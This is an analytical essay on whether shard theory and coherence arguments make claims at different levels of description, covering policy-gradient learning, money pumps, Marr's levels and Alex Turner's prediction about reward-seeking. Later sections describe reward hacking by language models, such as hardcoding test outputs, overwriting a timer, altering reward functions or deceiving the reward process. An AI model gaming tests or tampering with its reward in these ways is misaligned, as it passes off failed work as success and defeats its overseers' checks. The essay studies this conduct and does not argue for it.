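# Do shard theory and coherence arguments each make claims at only one level of description?

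## The two accounts and the levels at which an agent can be described

Shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner set out in 2022, is a hypothesis about how values form in people and in AI systems that learn from reward. According to the theory, training leaves an agent with many separate influences on its decisions, each active only in certain situations. Coherence arguments come from an older tradition in decision theory and are meant to show that an agent that avoids certain kinds of pointless loss must choose as though it were maximising a single numerical measure of value. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, are the best-known writers who draw on this tradition to warn that advanced AI would pursue unintended goals consistently and with catastrophic results.

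The two accounts seem to compete. In 2023, Daniel Filan introduced an interview with Pope on his podcast AXRP by asking whether superhuman AI will look like "ruthless coherent utility optimization, or more like a mishmash of contextually activated desires". Some readers answer that it could be both, because the desires belong to the mechanism and the optimisation to the behaviour. To judge that answer, we need to know what each account claims and what makes a claim "about mechanism", the latter being less clear than it sounds.

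### Reinforcement learning and shards

In reinforcement learning a system learns by trial and reward. Its policy is the function that turns what it observes into a probability for each action open to it. In modern systems a neural network computes this function, and the result depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, the network's weights. Training repeats a short cycle: the system observes a situation s and takes an action a, the environment or a human supervisor returns a number R (the reward), and the learning algorithm changes the weights θ. Shard theorists have mostly had in mind a family of algorithms known as policy-gradient methods, and the simplest of these makes the following change:

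new θ = θ + α · R · ∇ log π(a | s)

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gave to the action it took, ∇ gives the direction of change in the weights that raises the logarithm of that probability fastest, and α is the step size. A positive reward makes the action more probable in that situation, and a negative reward makes it less probable. Suppose a policy has one adjustable score for each of two actions, converts the scores to probabilities by the usual exponential rule, and starts at 50 per cent each. With a step size of 1, a single reward of 1 for the first action raises its probability to about 73 per cent. Because the network uses the same weights in many situations, the update also affects its behaviour in similar ones. Practical algorithms refine the rule, in particular by spreading credit for a reward over the earlier steps that led to it. The reward is still a multiplier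 in the update, and the rule does not require the network to contain a representation of reward.

A shard is a computation that is formed by past reinforcement and influences decisions when the context triggers it. Pope and Turner give the example of a baby with a pouch of juice. When the baby drinks, the taste triggers reward, and reinforcement strengthens whatever led to the sip, such as grabbing at the pouch. At this stage, the result is little more than a reflex. *Shard theory is it true for humans* retells the example and adds that the baby also moves around to find the pouch and models where it might be, and that reinforcement strengthens those steps too. The reflex develops into a computation that can use the baby's knowledge of the room to steer towards juice. It has most influence when juice is in view or in mind, and little at other times.

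A person has many shards. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, gives the example of a friend's smile. The smile reinforces the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to meet the friend or telling a joke, and so builds a contextual influence in favour of friendship. Several shards may be active at once and favour different actions. According to LessWrong's topic page *Shard Theory*, the shards of a large network can be sophisticated enough to be modelled as negotiating with each other.

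### Utility functions, coherence and money pumps

A utility function assigns a number to every outcome an agent might care about. For uncertain options, the agent weights each outcome's utility by its probability and adds up the results. It maximises expected utility if it always prefers the option with the larger sum. In an example from Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), an apple is worth 1, an orange 2 and a plum 0.5, and someone offers to trade the agent a coin flip for an apple. The agent would get one orange on heads and three plums on tails. The flip is worth ½ × 2 + ½ × 1.5 = 1.75, so the agent should accept the trade. The numbers mean nothing on their own, because doubling all of them or adding a million to each would leave every choice the same.

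Choices or preferences are coherent if one can represent them as maximising the expected value of a single utility function over a stated set of outcomes. The set needs to be stated because describing the outcomes differently can change whether the choices or preferences count as coherent.

A money pump is a series of trades that leads an agent with inconsistent preferences to pay for something it already had. In Yudkowsky's version, someone prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. Starting with a slice of mushroom, he pays a penny to swap it for pineapple, then swaps pineapple for onion and onion for mushroom. He ends up with mushroom again, a penny poorer. No utility function fits these preferences, because mushroom would need both a lower and a higher utility than onion. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson, in his 2022 book *Money-Pump Arguments*, adds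 the condition that the agent must know the whole series of offers in advance. Otherwise the loss might show only that the exploiter knew more. Money-pump arguments give a reason to obey the axioms from which formal theorems derive a utility function.

### What people mean by a level

The usual vocabulary for levels comes from the vision scientist David Marr, who distinguished three ways of studying a system that processes information. The computational level concerns what the system computes and why, the algorithmic level concerns the representations and procedure it uses, and the implementation level concerns the physical parts that carry out the procedure. Marr's *Representing visual information*, an early statement of the distinction, gives the example of the Fourier transform, a mathematical operation whose theory is independent of the algorithms for computing it. *The Non-Redundant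 Contributions of Marr's Three Levels of Analysis* (Bechtel and Shagrir, 2015) cites another of his examples, an adding machine. The fact that the machine adds belongs to the computational level, and its use of Arabic, Roman or binary numerals belongs to the algorithmic level.

The word "implementation" is ambiguous in the dispute over shards. Someone who suggests that shards are how a utility maximiser is "implemented" usually means the procedure it follows, which belongs to Marr's algorithmic level. Marr's own implementation level is physical, and *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) gives two examples of it, Python code on a MacBook and a human sorting index cards by hand. Neither side's position depends on which chips an AI runs on. The boundary between the two levels is less clear for neural networks, since *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) places artificial neurons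 and circuits at the implementation level. On that classification, a shard would be at the algorithmic level and the circuits that carry it out would be at the implementation level, but both would still be inside the system.

Equating Marr's computational level with behaviour, as *From cacophony to hierarchy* does, is also risky. Bechtel and Shagrir argue that Marr also wanted to explain why a system needs to compute one function and not another, and that this requires looking at its environment. They also distinguish his levels of analysis from levels of organisation, in which a whole is at a higher level than its parts. So although shards are parts of an agent, a statement about them is not necessarily at a lower level of analysis.

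A more thorough criticism comes from the philosopher David Danks (2013), in *Moving from Levels & Reduction to Dimensions & Constraints*. He argues that Marr's levels tie together commitments that can vary separately:

- realism, or which parts of a theory are supposed to exist inside the system;
- approximation, or how closely the theory is supposed to fit what the system does, lapses included;
- optimality, or whether the theorist claims that the behaviour is the best solution to some problem.

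To show that they are separable, Danks takes a model of how people learn causes from data. The model shows which answers would solve the problem but does not describe mental processes, so it belongs at the computational level. He then keeps the mathematics but claims instead that people do give these answers, whether or not they should. The new model is not computational in Marr's sense, because it does not explain why people answer as they do, and it is not algorithmic, because it does not describe a process. It therefore has no place in Marr's scheme, although it is an ordinary kind of theory.

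The sentence "this agent maximises expected utility" is ambiguous in this way. It may mean that the agent's choices fit some utility function, that an agent ought to choose like that, or that the agent calculates utilities and compares them. Danks imagines a person who answers 83 when asked for 76 plus 17, and notes that a theorist could count this against a model of addition or attribute it to distraction, which the model was never meant to cover. An agent that once pays a penny to end up where it started could likewise be treated as a counterexample or as a lapse outside the model's scope. The mathematics does not settle these questions, and *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) also warns that using a particular formalism need not commit a theory to a particular level. It would therefore be a mistake to classify a claim as behavioural merely because it mentions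 a utility function.

Marr's scheme leaves room for reconciling theories that seem to conflict. Danks grants that Bayesian and associationist models of causal learning, which posit different representations, can both be correct if one is computational and the other algorithmic. But he denies that theories at different levels are in general independent. On his account, one theory constrains another if someone who understands the implications should change their belief in the second when they change their belief in the first. For example, if a person uses one stored concept of a dog for several tasks, their performance at recognising dogs should correlate with their performance at inferring dogs' features. This claim about mental representation predicts behaviour, so it can conflict with a claim at another level.

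### Internal, behavioural and training claims

A cruder test avoids most of these difficulties. A claim about a finished system is internal if it could be true of that system and false of another that gives the same output on every possible input; otherwise, it is behavioural.

Two chess programs can play identically but choose their moves in different ways. The first is a planner, which generates candidate moves, works out the likely replies, scores the resulting positions and plays the move with the best score. The second is a lookup table, filled in beforehand by running the planner on every position and game history. No one could build so large a table, but the philosopher Ned Block used a similar imaginary one to argue against behavioural accounts of intelligence. "It defends its king when attacked" and "it would beat any human" are behavioural claims, because they must be true of both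 programs or of neither. "It considers alternatives before it moves" is an internal claim, because it is true of the planner but false of the table.

Yudkowsky's example of Robert, a hospital administrator, shows how the test applies to utility. Robert spends a fixed budget to save as many lives as he can. He accepts every option that costs less than $500,000 per life and rejects every option that costs more than $600,000, and no option falls in between. His choices fit a price of $510,000 per life as well as they fit $590,000, and Yudkowsky points out that Robert may never have thought of a figure. Saying that some consistent price fits his choices is a behavioural claim, whereas saying that he has a price in his head is an internal one.

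The test depends on what counts as an output. If response time counts, the planner and the table no longer match, so one has to specify the inputs and outputs first. Internal claims are also testable, because researchers can inspect and alter a neural network, and two networks with identical behaviour may react differently to the same alteration. Behaviour can also be evidence for an internal claim without settling it, as Danks's dog example suggests.

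"Every possible input" is a much stronger condition than "every input in training". Suppose an agent in a maze earns reward for reaching a goal, and in training the goal is always the only red object. A policy that heads for the goal and a policy that heads for red things will act alike throughout training, but they will act differently once a red object appears somewhere else. The number of such alternative policies grows very quickly with the number of signals a system receives. A system that receives 20 yes-or-no signals has 1,048,576 possible inputs. If training covers 10,000 of them, more than a million remain, and any way of responding to those is consistent with a perfect training record. What an AI would do in circumstances unlike its training is thus a question about behaviour, even when people phrase it in terms of the system's "values" or "real goals", and many disputes that sound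 like they are about hidden mechanism are about behaviour that no one has yet observed.

The test applies only to finished systems, but some claims in this dispute concern how systems come about. Two identical networks could have different origins if one was trained and an engineer typed in the other's weights from a printout. They would have the same behaviour and internals, but only the trained network would have a history of reinforcement. The definition of a shard refers to such a history, so calling a computation a shard makes a claim about its past as well as its present mechanism.

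Training claims, the third kind, are general claims about which behaviour or internals a given training process tends to produce, such as "Training on chess games tends to produce planners". Establishing this would require training many networks with different data and random starting weights and seeing how often planners appeared, rather than inspecting just one. LessWrong's page describes shard theory in these terms, as a research programme about the relationship between training variables and learned values. On the coherence side, someone who argues that capable agents will tend to become coherent, and not only that agents which avoid certain losses are coherent, is also making a training claim. Training claims don't fit a division into mechanism and behaviour, because two researchers could agree about every circuit and every output of an existing system and still expect different results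 from the next training run.

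## The case for dividing the dispute into mechanism and behaviour

On the two-level reading, shard theory is only about mechanism and coherence arguments are only about behaviour. If so, the dispute is like one between a person who says that Marr's adding machine works in binary and another who says that it gives correct sums. Both can be right, and neither has given the other a reason to change their mind. Charitably read, claims about training fit this scheme too. "Training builds shards" concerns the internals that training produces, so it belongs with mechanism, while "Capable agents tend to become coherent" concerns the behaviour that training produces, so it belongs with behaviour.

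The literature gives this reading a good deal of support. LessWrong's topic page describes shard theory as working towards "a mechanistic account" of learned values, and Pope told AXRP that one reason to study people is to find out how their values arise, "computationally speaking". *An ML interpretation of Shard Theory* (2023) interprets shards as loosely coupled subnetworks, each producing some behaviour that earned reward in the past. In a new situation, each subnetwork becomes active to the extent that the situation resembles those in which its behaviour earned reward. The active subnetworks then compete through a function such as softmax, which uses exponentials to turn scores into probabilities.

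The same post describes two other ways a network might work. Its separate parts might each interpret the situation, with a later stage turning the chosen action into movements. Or there might be no separable parts, only "one big circuit" that every reward adjusts slightly. Networks of all three kinds could in principle give the same output on every input, so telling them apart requires looking inside them. The evidence in early 2023 was mixed. In Inception V1, an image-recognition network, the detectors for curves, fur and dogs build on one another and are tightly intertwined, whereas researchers had found fairly independent circuits in language models. Hardly anyone had looked inside a large policy-gradient network, the case that matters most for shard theory.

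The usual coherence argument never mentions an agent's internals. *There are no coherence theorems*, which disputes the argument, summarises it as follows. Certain theorems supposedly show that an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless it can be represented as maximising expected utility. (A strategy is dominated if another available strategy is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none.) Sufficiently advanced agents will not pursue dominated strategies, so they will be representable as maximising expected utility. The post also collects similarly worded statements from proponents, who say that a system "acts like" a maximiser or that we can "view" its behaviour as corresponding to expected utilities. All of these descriptions would fit Robert, the hospital administrator, even though he may never have thought of a price per life.

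### Who has come close to saying this

No one seems to have stated the two-level reading outright, so it is best to treat it as a reconstruction. The closest proposal is from David Udell, who described shards as factored utility functions in 2022, while he was working on shard theory. An ideal agent's utility function would rank every possible world, which is far more than a brain can store. A limited agent could instead store the function in pieces, one term per shard, and use a shard when it notices an opportunity relevant to that shard's term.

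Factoring a utility function into shards can make it much smaller. If possible worlds differ in 30 yes-or-no features, a full table of utilities has 2³⁰ entries, or just over a billion. Ten shards that each depend on three features need eight entries apiece, or 80 altogether. But the sum of the ten terms can't express every pattern of value. If a beach house is worth having only in good health, and no shard covers both houses and health, the agent will misjudge some worlds. Udell accepts that the factoring loses information.

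Switching a shard off does not always change an agent's choice. When none of the options affects the supply of juice, a juice term adds the same amount to each option's total, so leaving it out cannot change which total is highest. An agent whose shards were inactive only on such occasions would behave as if it calculated every term every time. Its behaviour would be coherent even though its mechanism was a set of context-triggered parts, as the two-level reading requires.

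Udell expects shards to negotiate, and thinks their joint behaviour would resemble maximising a blended utility function only in the limit of perfect negotiation. When negotiation is imperfect, he expects familiar human failings. Someone might alternate between avoiding bars and binge drinking, because the shards that keep him away from alcohol lose control once a drink is in front of him. Udell thus uses shards to explain both approximately coherent behaviour and departures from it, which is more than a theory of mechanism alone would do.

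Ruthenis (2022), in *Broad Picture of Human Values*, also uses many shards to derive a single standard for judging worlds. He defines human flourishing as the state of the world that meets the least resistance from a person's shards. But people may have such a standard without choosing according to it.

Other writers reconcile the two accounts by proposing that shards come first and coherence later. *Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims* (Lang, 2023) reports Turner's suggestion that shards might come to terms with each other late in training, after which the AI would act as a coherent utility maximiser. In a 2026 discussion, *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?*, one contributor says that shard theory describes current language models fairly well and concludes that they are not maximisers. The contributor adds that the theory does not rule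 out later systems becoming maximisers, and expects greater intelligence and reflection to make them so. On the two-level reading, by contrast, a single system could have both shards and coherence at once, and we could not use shard theory to determine whether today's models behave like maximisers.

### Three theses that are easy to confuse

Someone who says the two sides "are talking about different levels" could mean the two-level reading proper, that each side speaks of only one level. They could also mean the weaker claim that each side mainly emphasises one level, or the compatibility claim that everything the two sides assert could be true together.

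Different evidence would refute each of these theses. A claim about behaviour by shard theorists, or about internals by coherence pessimists, would refute the two-level reading if it were part of their case and not a stray remark. A few such claims would not refute the thesis about emphasis. Refuting the compatibility claim requires assertions from the two sides that cannot all be true.

The compatibility claim can therefore be true even if the two-level reading is false. If the person who says that the adding machine works in binary also says that it never makes a mistake, she is now talking about behaviour too, but she still agrees with the person who says that its sums are correct. Two claims can also conflict when each keeps to one level. If one person says that a chess program consists entirely of a list of ten moves, and another says that it can finish any game, they cannot both be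 right. This is the kind of constraint between levels that Danks had in mind, and it means that even if the two-level reading were entirely correct, that would not show that the two sides agree.

### Asserting and implying

A quick objection to the two-level reading is that every theory of mechanism has consequences for behaviour. A chess program that consists of ten moves, for example, will stop after ten moves. If having such consequences counts as making claims about behaviour, then no theory makes claims only about mechanism, and the two-level reading is false for a reason unrelated to shards.

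A defender can reply by distinguishing what a theory's proponents assert from what the theory implies. Proponents assert a claim when they put it forward as part of the theory and accept that they are wrong if it is false. A theory implies whatever follows from it, often with the help of further premises, whether or not anyone has noticed. An engineer who says that a bridge hangs from steel cables has implied, given how steel expands, that the bridge will sag a little in hot weather, but she has not asserted this and may not have thought about it.

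This reply is fair, but it supports only the two-level reading, which is about what the two sides say. The compatibility claim is also false if what one side says implies that the other is wrong. If the existence of shards strictly implied that an agent would behave incoherently, shard theory and the prediction of coherence could not both be true, even if no shard theorist had ever mentioned behaviour. If the implication needs a further premise, someone can accept both by rejecting that premise.

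How much shard theory implies depends on which claims one includes in it. Lang regards the statement that shards are context-triggered computations which helped to steer towards reward as closer to a definition than a claim. For a system trained purely by policy gradients, he finds it hard to derive from it any prediction that is both falsifiable and not obvious. The definition also leaves out some of what training strengthens. If an agent takes a useless step just before a rewarded one, reinforcement strengthens both, although the useless step belongs to no shard. Lang lists more specific claims separately: that shards are inactive most of the time, that their bids for actions add up in the network's last layer before a softmax, and that they use a model of the world to bid for whole plans. With each addition, the theory predicts more about what the agent will do.

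Some defenders of the theory are keen to draw such consequences. They deny that one can explain whatever people do by saying that a shard caused it, and they cite experiments in which people obeyed cruel orders from an authoritative man in a lab coat. The theory predicts deference there because similar situations had reinforced it in the past, and equal deference around chihuahuas would count against the theory. The prediction also needs a premise about how the people grew up. But a proponent who offers it as a test of the theory has made a claim about behaviour, and can no longer say that the theory is only about mechanism.

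The coherence side has a similar gap in the other direction, from behaviour to mechanism. The conclusion that an advanced agent will be representable as a maximiser implies nothing about its internals without a premise about which mechanisms can produce such behaviour. A pessimist who adds that premise is making a claim about internals in addition to the coherence argument.

### Two shards, three items and three rooms

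A small example shows how much the mechanism leaves open about behaviour. Its numbers are only illustrative, because there was no way to attach numbers to shard theory's concepts, as Baker (2022) complains in *A framework and open questions for game theoretic shard modeling*. An agent can hold one of three items, A, B or C. Shard 1 bids 2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C, and shard 2 bids 0 for A, 1 for B and 2 for C. The agent takes whichever item on offer has the highest total bid.

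Suppose first that both shards are always active, with a fixed weight of 0.7 for shard 1 and 0.3 for shard 2:

- A: 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 0 = 1.4
- B: 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 1 = 1.0
- C: 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 2 = 0.6

The agent always prefers A to B and B to C. If each shard bids for a gamble by averaging its bids for the possible results, the totals for gambles are averages too. A coin flip between A and C is worth 1.0, the same as B. The totals are therefore a utility function, and an observer could not tell this agent from one with a single table that read 1.4, 1.0, 0.6. Other fixed weights would give other totals, but the agent would still be coherent. Here the two-level reading is exactly right. (If the totals went through a softmax, the agent would choose A over B only about 60 per cent of the time, and it would resemble a maximiser only if the differences between totals were larger.)

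Now change nothing except the triggers. Shard 1 alone is active in rooms 1 and 2, and shard 2 alone is active in room 3. Each swap costs one cent, which both shards count as a loss of 0.1. The agent starts in room 2 with C and accepts every offer it meets:

| Room | Active shard | Swap on offer | Gain in the active shard's bid | Agent now holds | Paid so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | B for C | from 0 to 1 | B | 1 cent |
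| 1 | 1 | A for B | from 1 to 2 | A | 2 cents |
| 3 | 2 | C for A | from 0 to 2 | C | 3 cents |

The agent has C again and is three cents poorer. It has preferred B to C, A to B and C to A, and no utility function over the three items fits those choices. It is in the same position as the man with the pizza, though each of its shards has consistent preferences. Two swaps would be enough to lose it money, trading C for A in room 1 and A for C in room 3, because the loss comes from the active shard changing between rooms.

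The agent in the table is also short-sighted. Suppose instead that it meets Gustafsson's condition and knows all the offers in advance, and that each shard bids according to the item the agent will end up with. If the agent holds B in room 1 and takes A, it will swap A for C in room 3. Shard 1 bids more for B than for C, so the agent keeps B. It finishes with B and one cent poorer, which is an ordinary purchase. Memory can also prevent the full loss. *Decision theory doesn't prove that useful strong AIs will...* mentions a rule of refusing any action that, together with one's earlier actions, would complete a sure loss. An agent with that rule would refuse the swap in room 3 and leave with A, two cents poorer. The shards and their triggers are unchanged in both cases, so context-triggered shards do not by themselves make an agent exploitable.

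We can also restore coherence by describing the outcomes differently, without changing the agent's behaviour. Suppose an outcome is an item together with the room in which the agent holds it. In rooms 1 and 2, A is worth 2, B is worth 1 and C is worth 0. In room 3, A is worth 0, B is worth 1 and C is worth 2. Every swap in the table now raises the agent's utility by more than the cent costs, and there is no cycle, because C in room 2 and C in room 3 are different outcomes. This redescription can be natural. For example, a traveller who pays to swap sunglasses for an umbrella in the rain, and pays again to swap back in the sun, has not been cheated. The redescription would be less natural if the agent meant to sell the item after leaving the rooms and cared only about the price.

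*Is strong coherence anti-natural?* (DragonGod, 2023) raises an objection to any reconciliation. It defines strong coherence as decision-making that approximately maximises the expected value of "a single fixed utility function over states". DragonGod argues that no such function fits an agent made of shards, because shards carry different weights in different contexts. This does not follow as stated, because although the weights in the example vary from room to room, the function of item and room is fixed, and the room is part of the state of the world. A commenter on the post similarly suggests that whatever process fits an agent's shards to its contexts might itself count as a fixed goal.

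The objection has force once the agent can make choices in one room that take effect in another. Suppose that in room 1 it can pick up either A or C for free and carry it into room 3. A maximiser of the room-and-item function would take C, because in room 3 C is worth 2 and A is worth nothing. But only shard 1 is active in room 1, and if that shard bids for items in the same way wherever the agent will use them, the agent takes A. In room 3 it then pays a cent to exchange A for C, which it could have had for free. To call this coherent, we would also have to count the place where the agent made its choice as part of the outcome. We can keep adding details like this, and Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, has argued that any behaviour can be called coherent in the end.

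Whether an agent made of shards looks coherent from outside therefore depends on what activates the shards and on what we count as an outcome. If the shards have fixed weights, or are inactive only when their terms would make no difference, the agent is coherent over items alone. If a shard can be inactive while something it bids for is at stake, the agent may be coherent only over a more detailed set of outcomes. Shard theory gives us reason to expect the second case, because it ties a shard's activity to how closely the present situation resembles those in which reinforcement took place. A situation can greatly affect what a shard bids for without resembling any of those.

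## Shard theory's prediction that trained systems will not seek reward for its own sake

In December 2022, the alignment researcher Lawrence Chan condensed shard theory into nine theses. Chan was not in the group developing the theory, and he warned that he had probably misrepresented their beliefs in places. His list still gives a good idea of how varied the theory's claims are.

| Chan's thesis | Kind of claim |
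|---|---|
| 1. Agents are well modelled as being made of shards | Internal, though the definition of a shard adds a claim about its origin |
| 2. Shards mostly concern things in the agent's model of the world, not sensations or reward | Internal |
| 3. Active shards bid for plans in ways that reinforcement has shaped | Internal |
| 4. The reward function is a poor model of what the agent optimises for | Training claim about behaviour |
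| 5. Shards that pursue goals strategically will gain control | Training claim about internals |
| 6. Final values depend heavily on the path of training and little on the network's architecture | Training |
| 7. Developers can reliably shape final values through the reward schedule | Training |
| 8. "Goal misgeneralisation" is not a problem for alignment | Advice to researchers, resting on thesis 7 |
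| 9. The theory describes how human values form | Training claim about people |

This sorting of the theses is rough. "Values" in theses 6 and 7 could refer to internals or to behaviour. Thesis 8 is only that researchers don't need a separate theory of why systems pursue the wrong goal in new situations, because researchers can learn to shape the goals directly. But at most the first three theses are about mechanism alone, and thesis 4 is plainly about what trained agents do.

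### A definition that does not require looking inside

Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) is the main defence of thesis 4, and Chan thought it was probably the first real post on shard theory. Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser if it gets a lot of reward and reliably chooses reward without task completion over task completion without reward. For example, it would choose the reward for eating pizza, without the pizza, over pizza without the reward. Turner says an agent can meet this definition without representing reward explicitly or searching for ways to get it. So if two systems give the same output on every input, either both are reward optimisers or neither is, even if one is a planner and the other a lookup table.

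A perfect training record cannot show whether a system seeks reward for its own sake, because completing the task in training usually also earns the reward. Testing this requires finding or constructing situations in which the system can complete the task or get the reward, but not both. This makes shard theory's prediction hard to test, but it is still a claim about what the system would do.

Turner predicted that training neural networks by reinforcement would not produce agents that value reward primarily and for its own sake. The essay allows that intelligent agents will have weaker, secondary values around reward, so a system that sometimes seeks reward would not contradict his prediction. In the discussion under Chan's post, Turner gave rough odds of 2 to 5 per cent that agents would decide mainly on the basis of reward, or of something very close to it, and about 60 per cent that they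 would care about it at least somewhat for its own sake.

This prediction can be stated without mentioning shards, and Lang lists it among the theory's claims that involve none. A defender of the two-level reading could therefore object that it is not really part of shard theory. But Turner derives it from the same account of learning that yields shards, and if reinforcement regularly produced agents that gave up their tasks for reward, that would also count against thesis 2.

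### Why reward need not become the goal

Turner illustrates the mechanism with someone who goes for pizza with friends after work. The taste releases reward in the brain, and learning then strengthens the thoughts and decisions that led to the bite, such as "the pizza shop is nearby" or "it'll be fun to hang out with my friends". None of these thoughts is about reward. If the person had been thinking about how rewarding the pizza would be, learning would have strengthened that thought and made him slightly more interested in reward as such. Turner accepts that this can happen but sees no reason to expect it by default. An agent that puts away rubbish in a blue room could learn to act for the sake of blue walls, and he thinks a focus on reward is no more likely than that early in training.

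In November 2022 Turner corrected part of this account. He had originally written that policy-gradient methods reinforce the computations that come before a reward, which is not true in general. He now says that reward makes certain kinds of action more likely in certain kinds of situation. This claim fits the policy-gradient update rule and is less specific about the system's internals, because many different computations could make the same action more likely.

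A further argument concerns agents that understand how their training works. Suppose a trainer presses a button to reinforce a robot whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Once the robot understands how this works, it could press the button itself, but that would strengthen the habit of pressing it and make the robot tidy less. A robot that already cares about tidiness therefore has a reason to leave the button alone. Turner thinks people who avoid addictive drugs reason in much the same way. A robot that hit the button by accident before it understood this would become more likely to hit it again, so he recommends keeping the button out of reach until the robot can foresee the consequences.

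The prediction depends on the robot learning to care about rubbish before it learns about reward. Otherwise, it will have no existing value to protect. Turner later decided that this assumption is false for language models.

### Whether training selects for reward-seekers

Training keeps whatever changes raise reward, but Turner argues that this does not show it will produce agents that want reward. Evolution selected our ancestors for inclusive genetic fitness, roughly their success in passing on copies of their genes, so the same reasoning would wrongly predict that people make that fitness their goal. He adds that selection for reward is equally selection for anything that always goes with it. In the maze where the goal is the only red object, for example, training selects just as strongly for reaching the goal and for reaching red things as for getting reward.

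Chan agrees that reward is not always the target, but he thinks this reply weakens as training becomes broader. If the developer adds mazes in which the goal is blue, a policy that heads for red things loses reward, and further training will remove it. Once the curriculum contains mazes, sonnets and programming problems, few features other than reward are common to every success. Chan therefore expects training to favour systems that act on a representation of reward. He borrows a comparison from Rohin Shah, in which treating reward as the agent's target is like using Newtonian mechanics and treating it as a chisel that shapes the agent is like using general relativity. Newtonian mechanics is wrong in places, but it is simpler and good enough for most purposes.

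Turner had partly anticipated the point in his essay, conceding that a broad curriculum might strengthen reward-related thinking across many tasks, while each task-specific skill is reinforced only in its own setting. But such a curriculum selects just as strongly for doing each of the rewarded activities.

In his reply to Chan, Turner attacks arguments from selection more generally. Wolves will not evolve sniper rifles, even though rifles would make them far fitter, because no series of mutations leads there. Similarly, training can strengthen only what an agent happens to try. Turner imagines a glitch that would give AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft-playing program, a million points of reward for a sequence of 300 precise actions. The program would practically never stumble on the sequence, so no update would favour it. He also notes that agents regularly die in the video games on which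 they train, which a perfect maximiser of training reward would not do.

Steven Byrnes, a researcher who studies brain-like AI, objected to Chan on different grounds. He argued that programmers do not want their system to cheat and they choose the training method, so their decisions about the next training run may eliminate a tendency that prevailed in the last one. Chan answered that programmers also judge their systems by some measure, and will end up selecting for high scores on it. Turner thought this selection would be weak. Choosing the best of 12 training runs, for example, narrows the possibilities by a factor of only 12, whereas a single run makes a vast number of small adjustments to the weights.

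Turner's replies count against the idea that training produces perfect maximisers, but Chan only has to show that the tendencies which survive many different tasks are closer to "get a high score" than to anything else. The obvious alternative is "do what the task asks", which survives equally well as long as the grading is accurate. When the grader makes a mistake, such as passing a program that has only memorised the test answers, the update favours getting a high score. How often graders make exploitable mistakes therefore matters more to this dispute than the arguments about wolves or evolution.

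### Gwern's two-armed machine

In September 2023 Turner added a note limiting his essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, including the widely used REINFORCE and PPO. Model-free methods improve a policy directly from the rewards it receives, without building a model of the environment for planning. The limit excludes systems such as DeepMind's AlphaZero, which searches possible board-game moves for those with a high predicted value.

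The pseudonymous writer Gwern argues that the claim fails even within this limit, because a model-free method can train a network to pursue reward. Gwern's example is a gambling machine with two arms, only one of which pays. A simple network with no input, trained by REINFORCE, learns to pull the left arm. If the experimenter then stops the training and swaps the arms, the network keeps pulling the left one, which no longer pays. The experimenter could instead train a recurrent network, which has a memory, feeding it the history of its rewards and swapping the arms from time to time. After training ends and its weights are fixed, this network may respond to another swap by pulling the wrong arm five times and then switching to the one that pays, because it has learned to respond to reward and not merely to pull a particular arm.

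The example shows that even if a training method is model-free, we cannot infer that the networks it trains will not pursue reward. Turner can still deny that the recurrent network is a reward optimiser in his sense, because its whole task is to pull the arm that yields reward, so the task and the reward never conflict. To test whether it is one, we would need a task with a result separate from the reward, such as a tidy room, and then check whether the network would leave the room untidy to raise the reward number that the experimenter feeds into it.

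Gwern describes the recurrent network as having learned something equivalent to a Bayesian model of the machine, but adds that a one-line rule could replace it. The rule, which contains no model, repeats the last action if the sum of past rewards is high enough and otherwise switches arms. If the rule and the network always made the same choices, Turner's definition would have to classify them the same way, and the claim that the network plans with a model would be a separate claim about the network's internals.

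### Reward hacking and Turner's forecasts

By 2025, language models trained with reinforcement learning often cheated on programming tasks, and people asked Turner whether this refuted his prediction. He replied in December 2025 that "reward hacking", the usual term for such cheating, covers two different behaviours. In reward optimisation, the AI tries to increase the reward signal for its own sake, for instance by overwriting its reward function to always return the largest possible number. In specification gaming, the AI finds an unintended solution that scores well, such as hardcoding the correct output for each test instead of writing the program. Turner says that almost all the reward hacking researchers have observed is specification gaming, which his prediction never excluded.

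The line between reward tampering and specification gaming is not always easy to draw. Readers of Turner's essay discussed an AI that was supposed to make a function run faster but instead overwrote the timer to return zero. One thought this looked like reward tampering. Another replied that the timer, like a camera, is an input to the reward function rather than part of it, so overwriting it is specification gaming. A third doubted that the distinction matters in practice, since a system that games every specification behaves much like one that pursues reward, except when it can overwrite the reward value itself.

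Turner has withdrawn his argument that reward could become a system's main goal only if the system started thinking about it early in training, when it would not yet know that reward existed. The argument seems right for people, who come to value friends and hobbies long before they hear about the brain's reward system. But a language model has read about reward, and about AI systems that pursue it, before reinforcement learning begins. Thoughts about reward may therefore be present from the start, and training can strengthen them. Turner now considers reward optimisation more likely than he did in 2022. He also suspects that stories about AI that seeks reward could lead models to imitate that behaviour, and he thinks it would be easy to deliberately make a language model prioritise reward.

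He still predicts that reinforcement learning will not turn a system into a reward optimiser spontaneously, and he has made two forecasts that would show him to be wrong. The first would come true if a peer-reviewed paper, a major laboratory's technical report or a credible replication described a system trained by reinforcement learning that met all of these conditions:

- given a clear choice, it picks more reward without task completion over task completion without more reward more than 70 per cent of the time, across diverse tasks;
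- the behaviour comes from standard training, not from instructions to maximise reward or from training on demonstrations of doing so;
- the system tries to influence the reward signal itself, for example by altering the reward function or deceiving the process that assigns reward.

The second forecast, about the cause, requires that the first come true and that there be evidence the system is not just acting out what it has read about AI. Researchers could provide this evidence by replicating the result in a model that had never seen text about AI, showing that the behaviour persists after they remove the stereotype of badly behaved AI, or tracing the behaviour to reinforcement learning alone.

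No published result appears to have met the first set of conditions by October 2026, and the second forecast cannot come true unless they are met. The last condition in the list makes the forecast narrower than the 2022 definition. A system that always gave up its task for reward but never interfered with how the reward was assigned would be a reward optimiser under that definition, but it would fulfil neither forecast. Turner has said which choices by a trained system would count against him, which matters for the two-level reading because it means he asserts a claim about behaviour rather than merely implying one.

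### Whether the claim is about choices or motives

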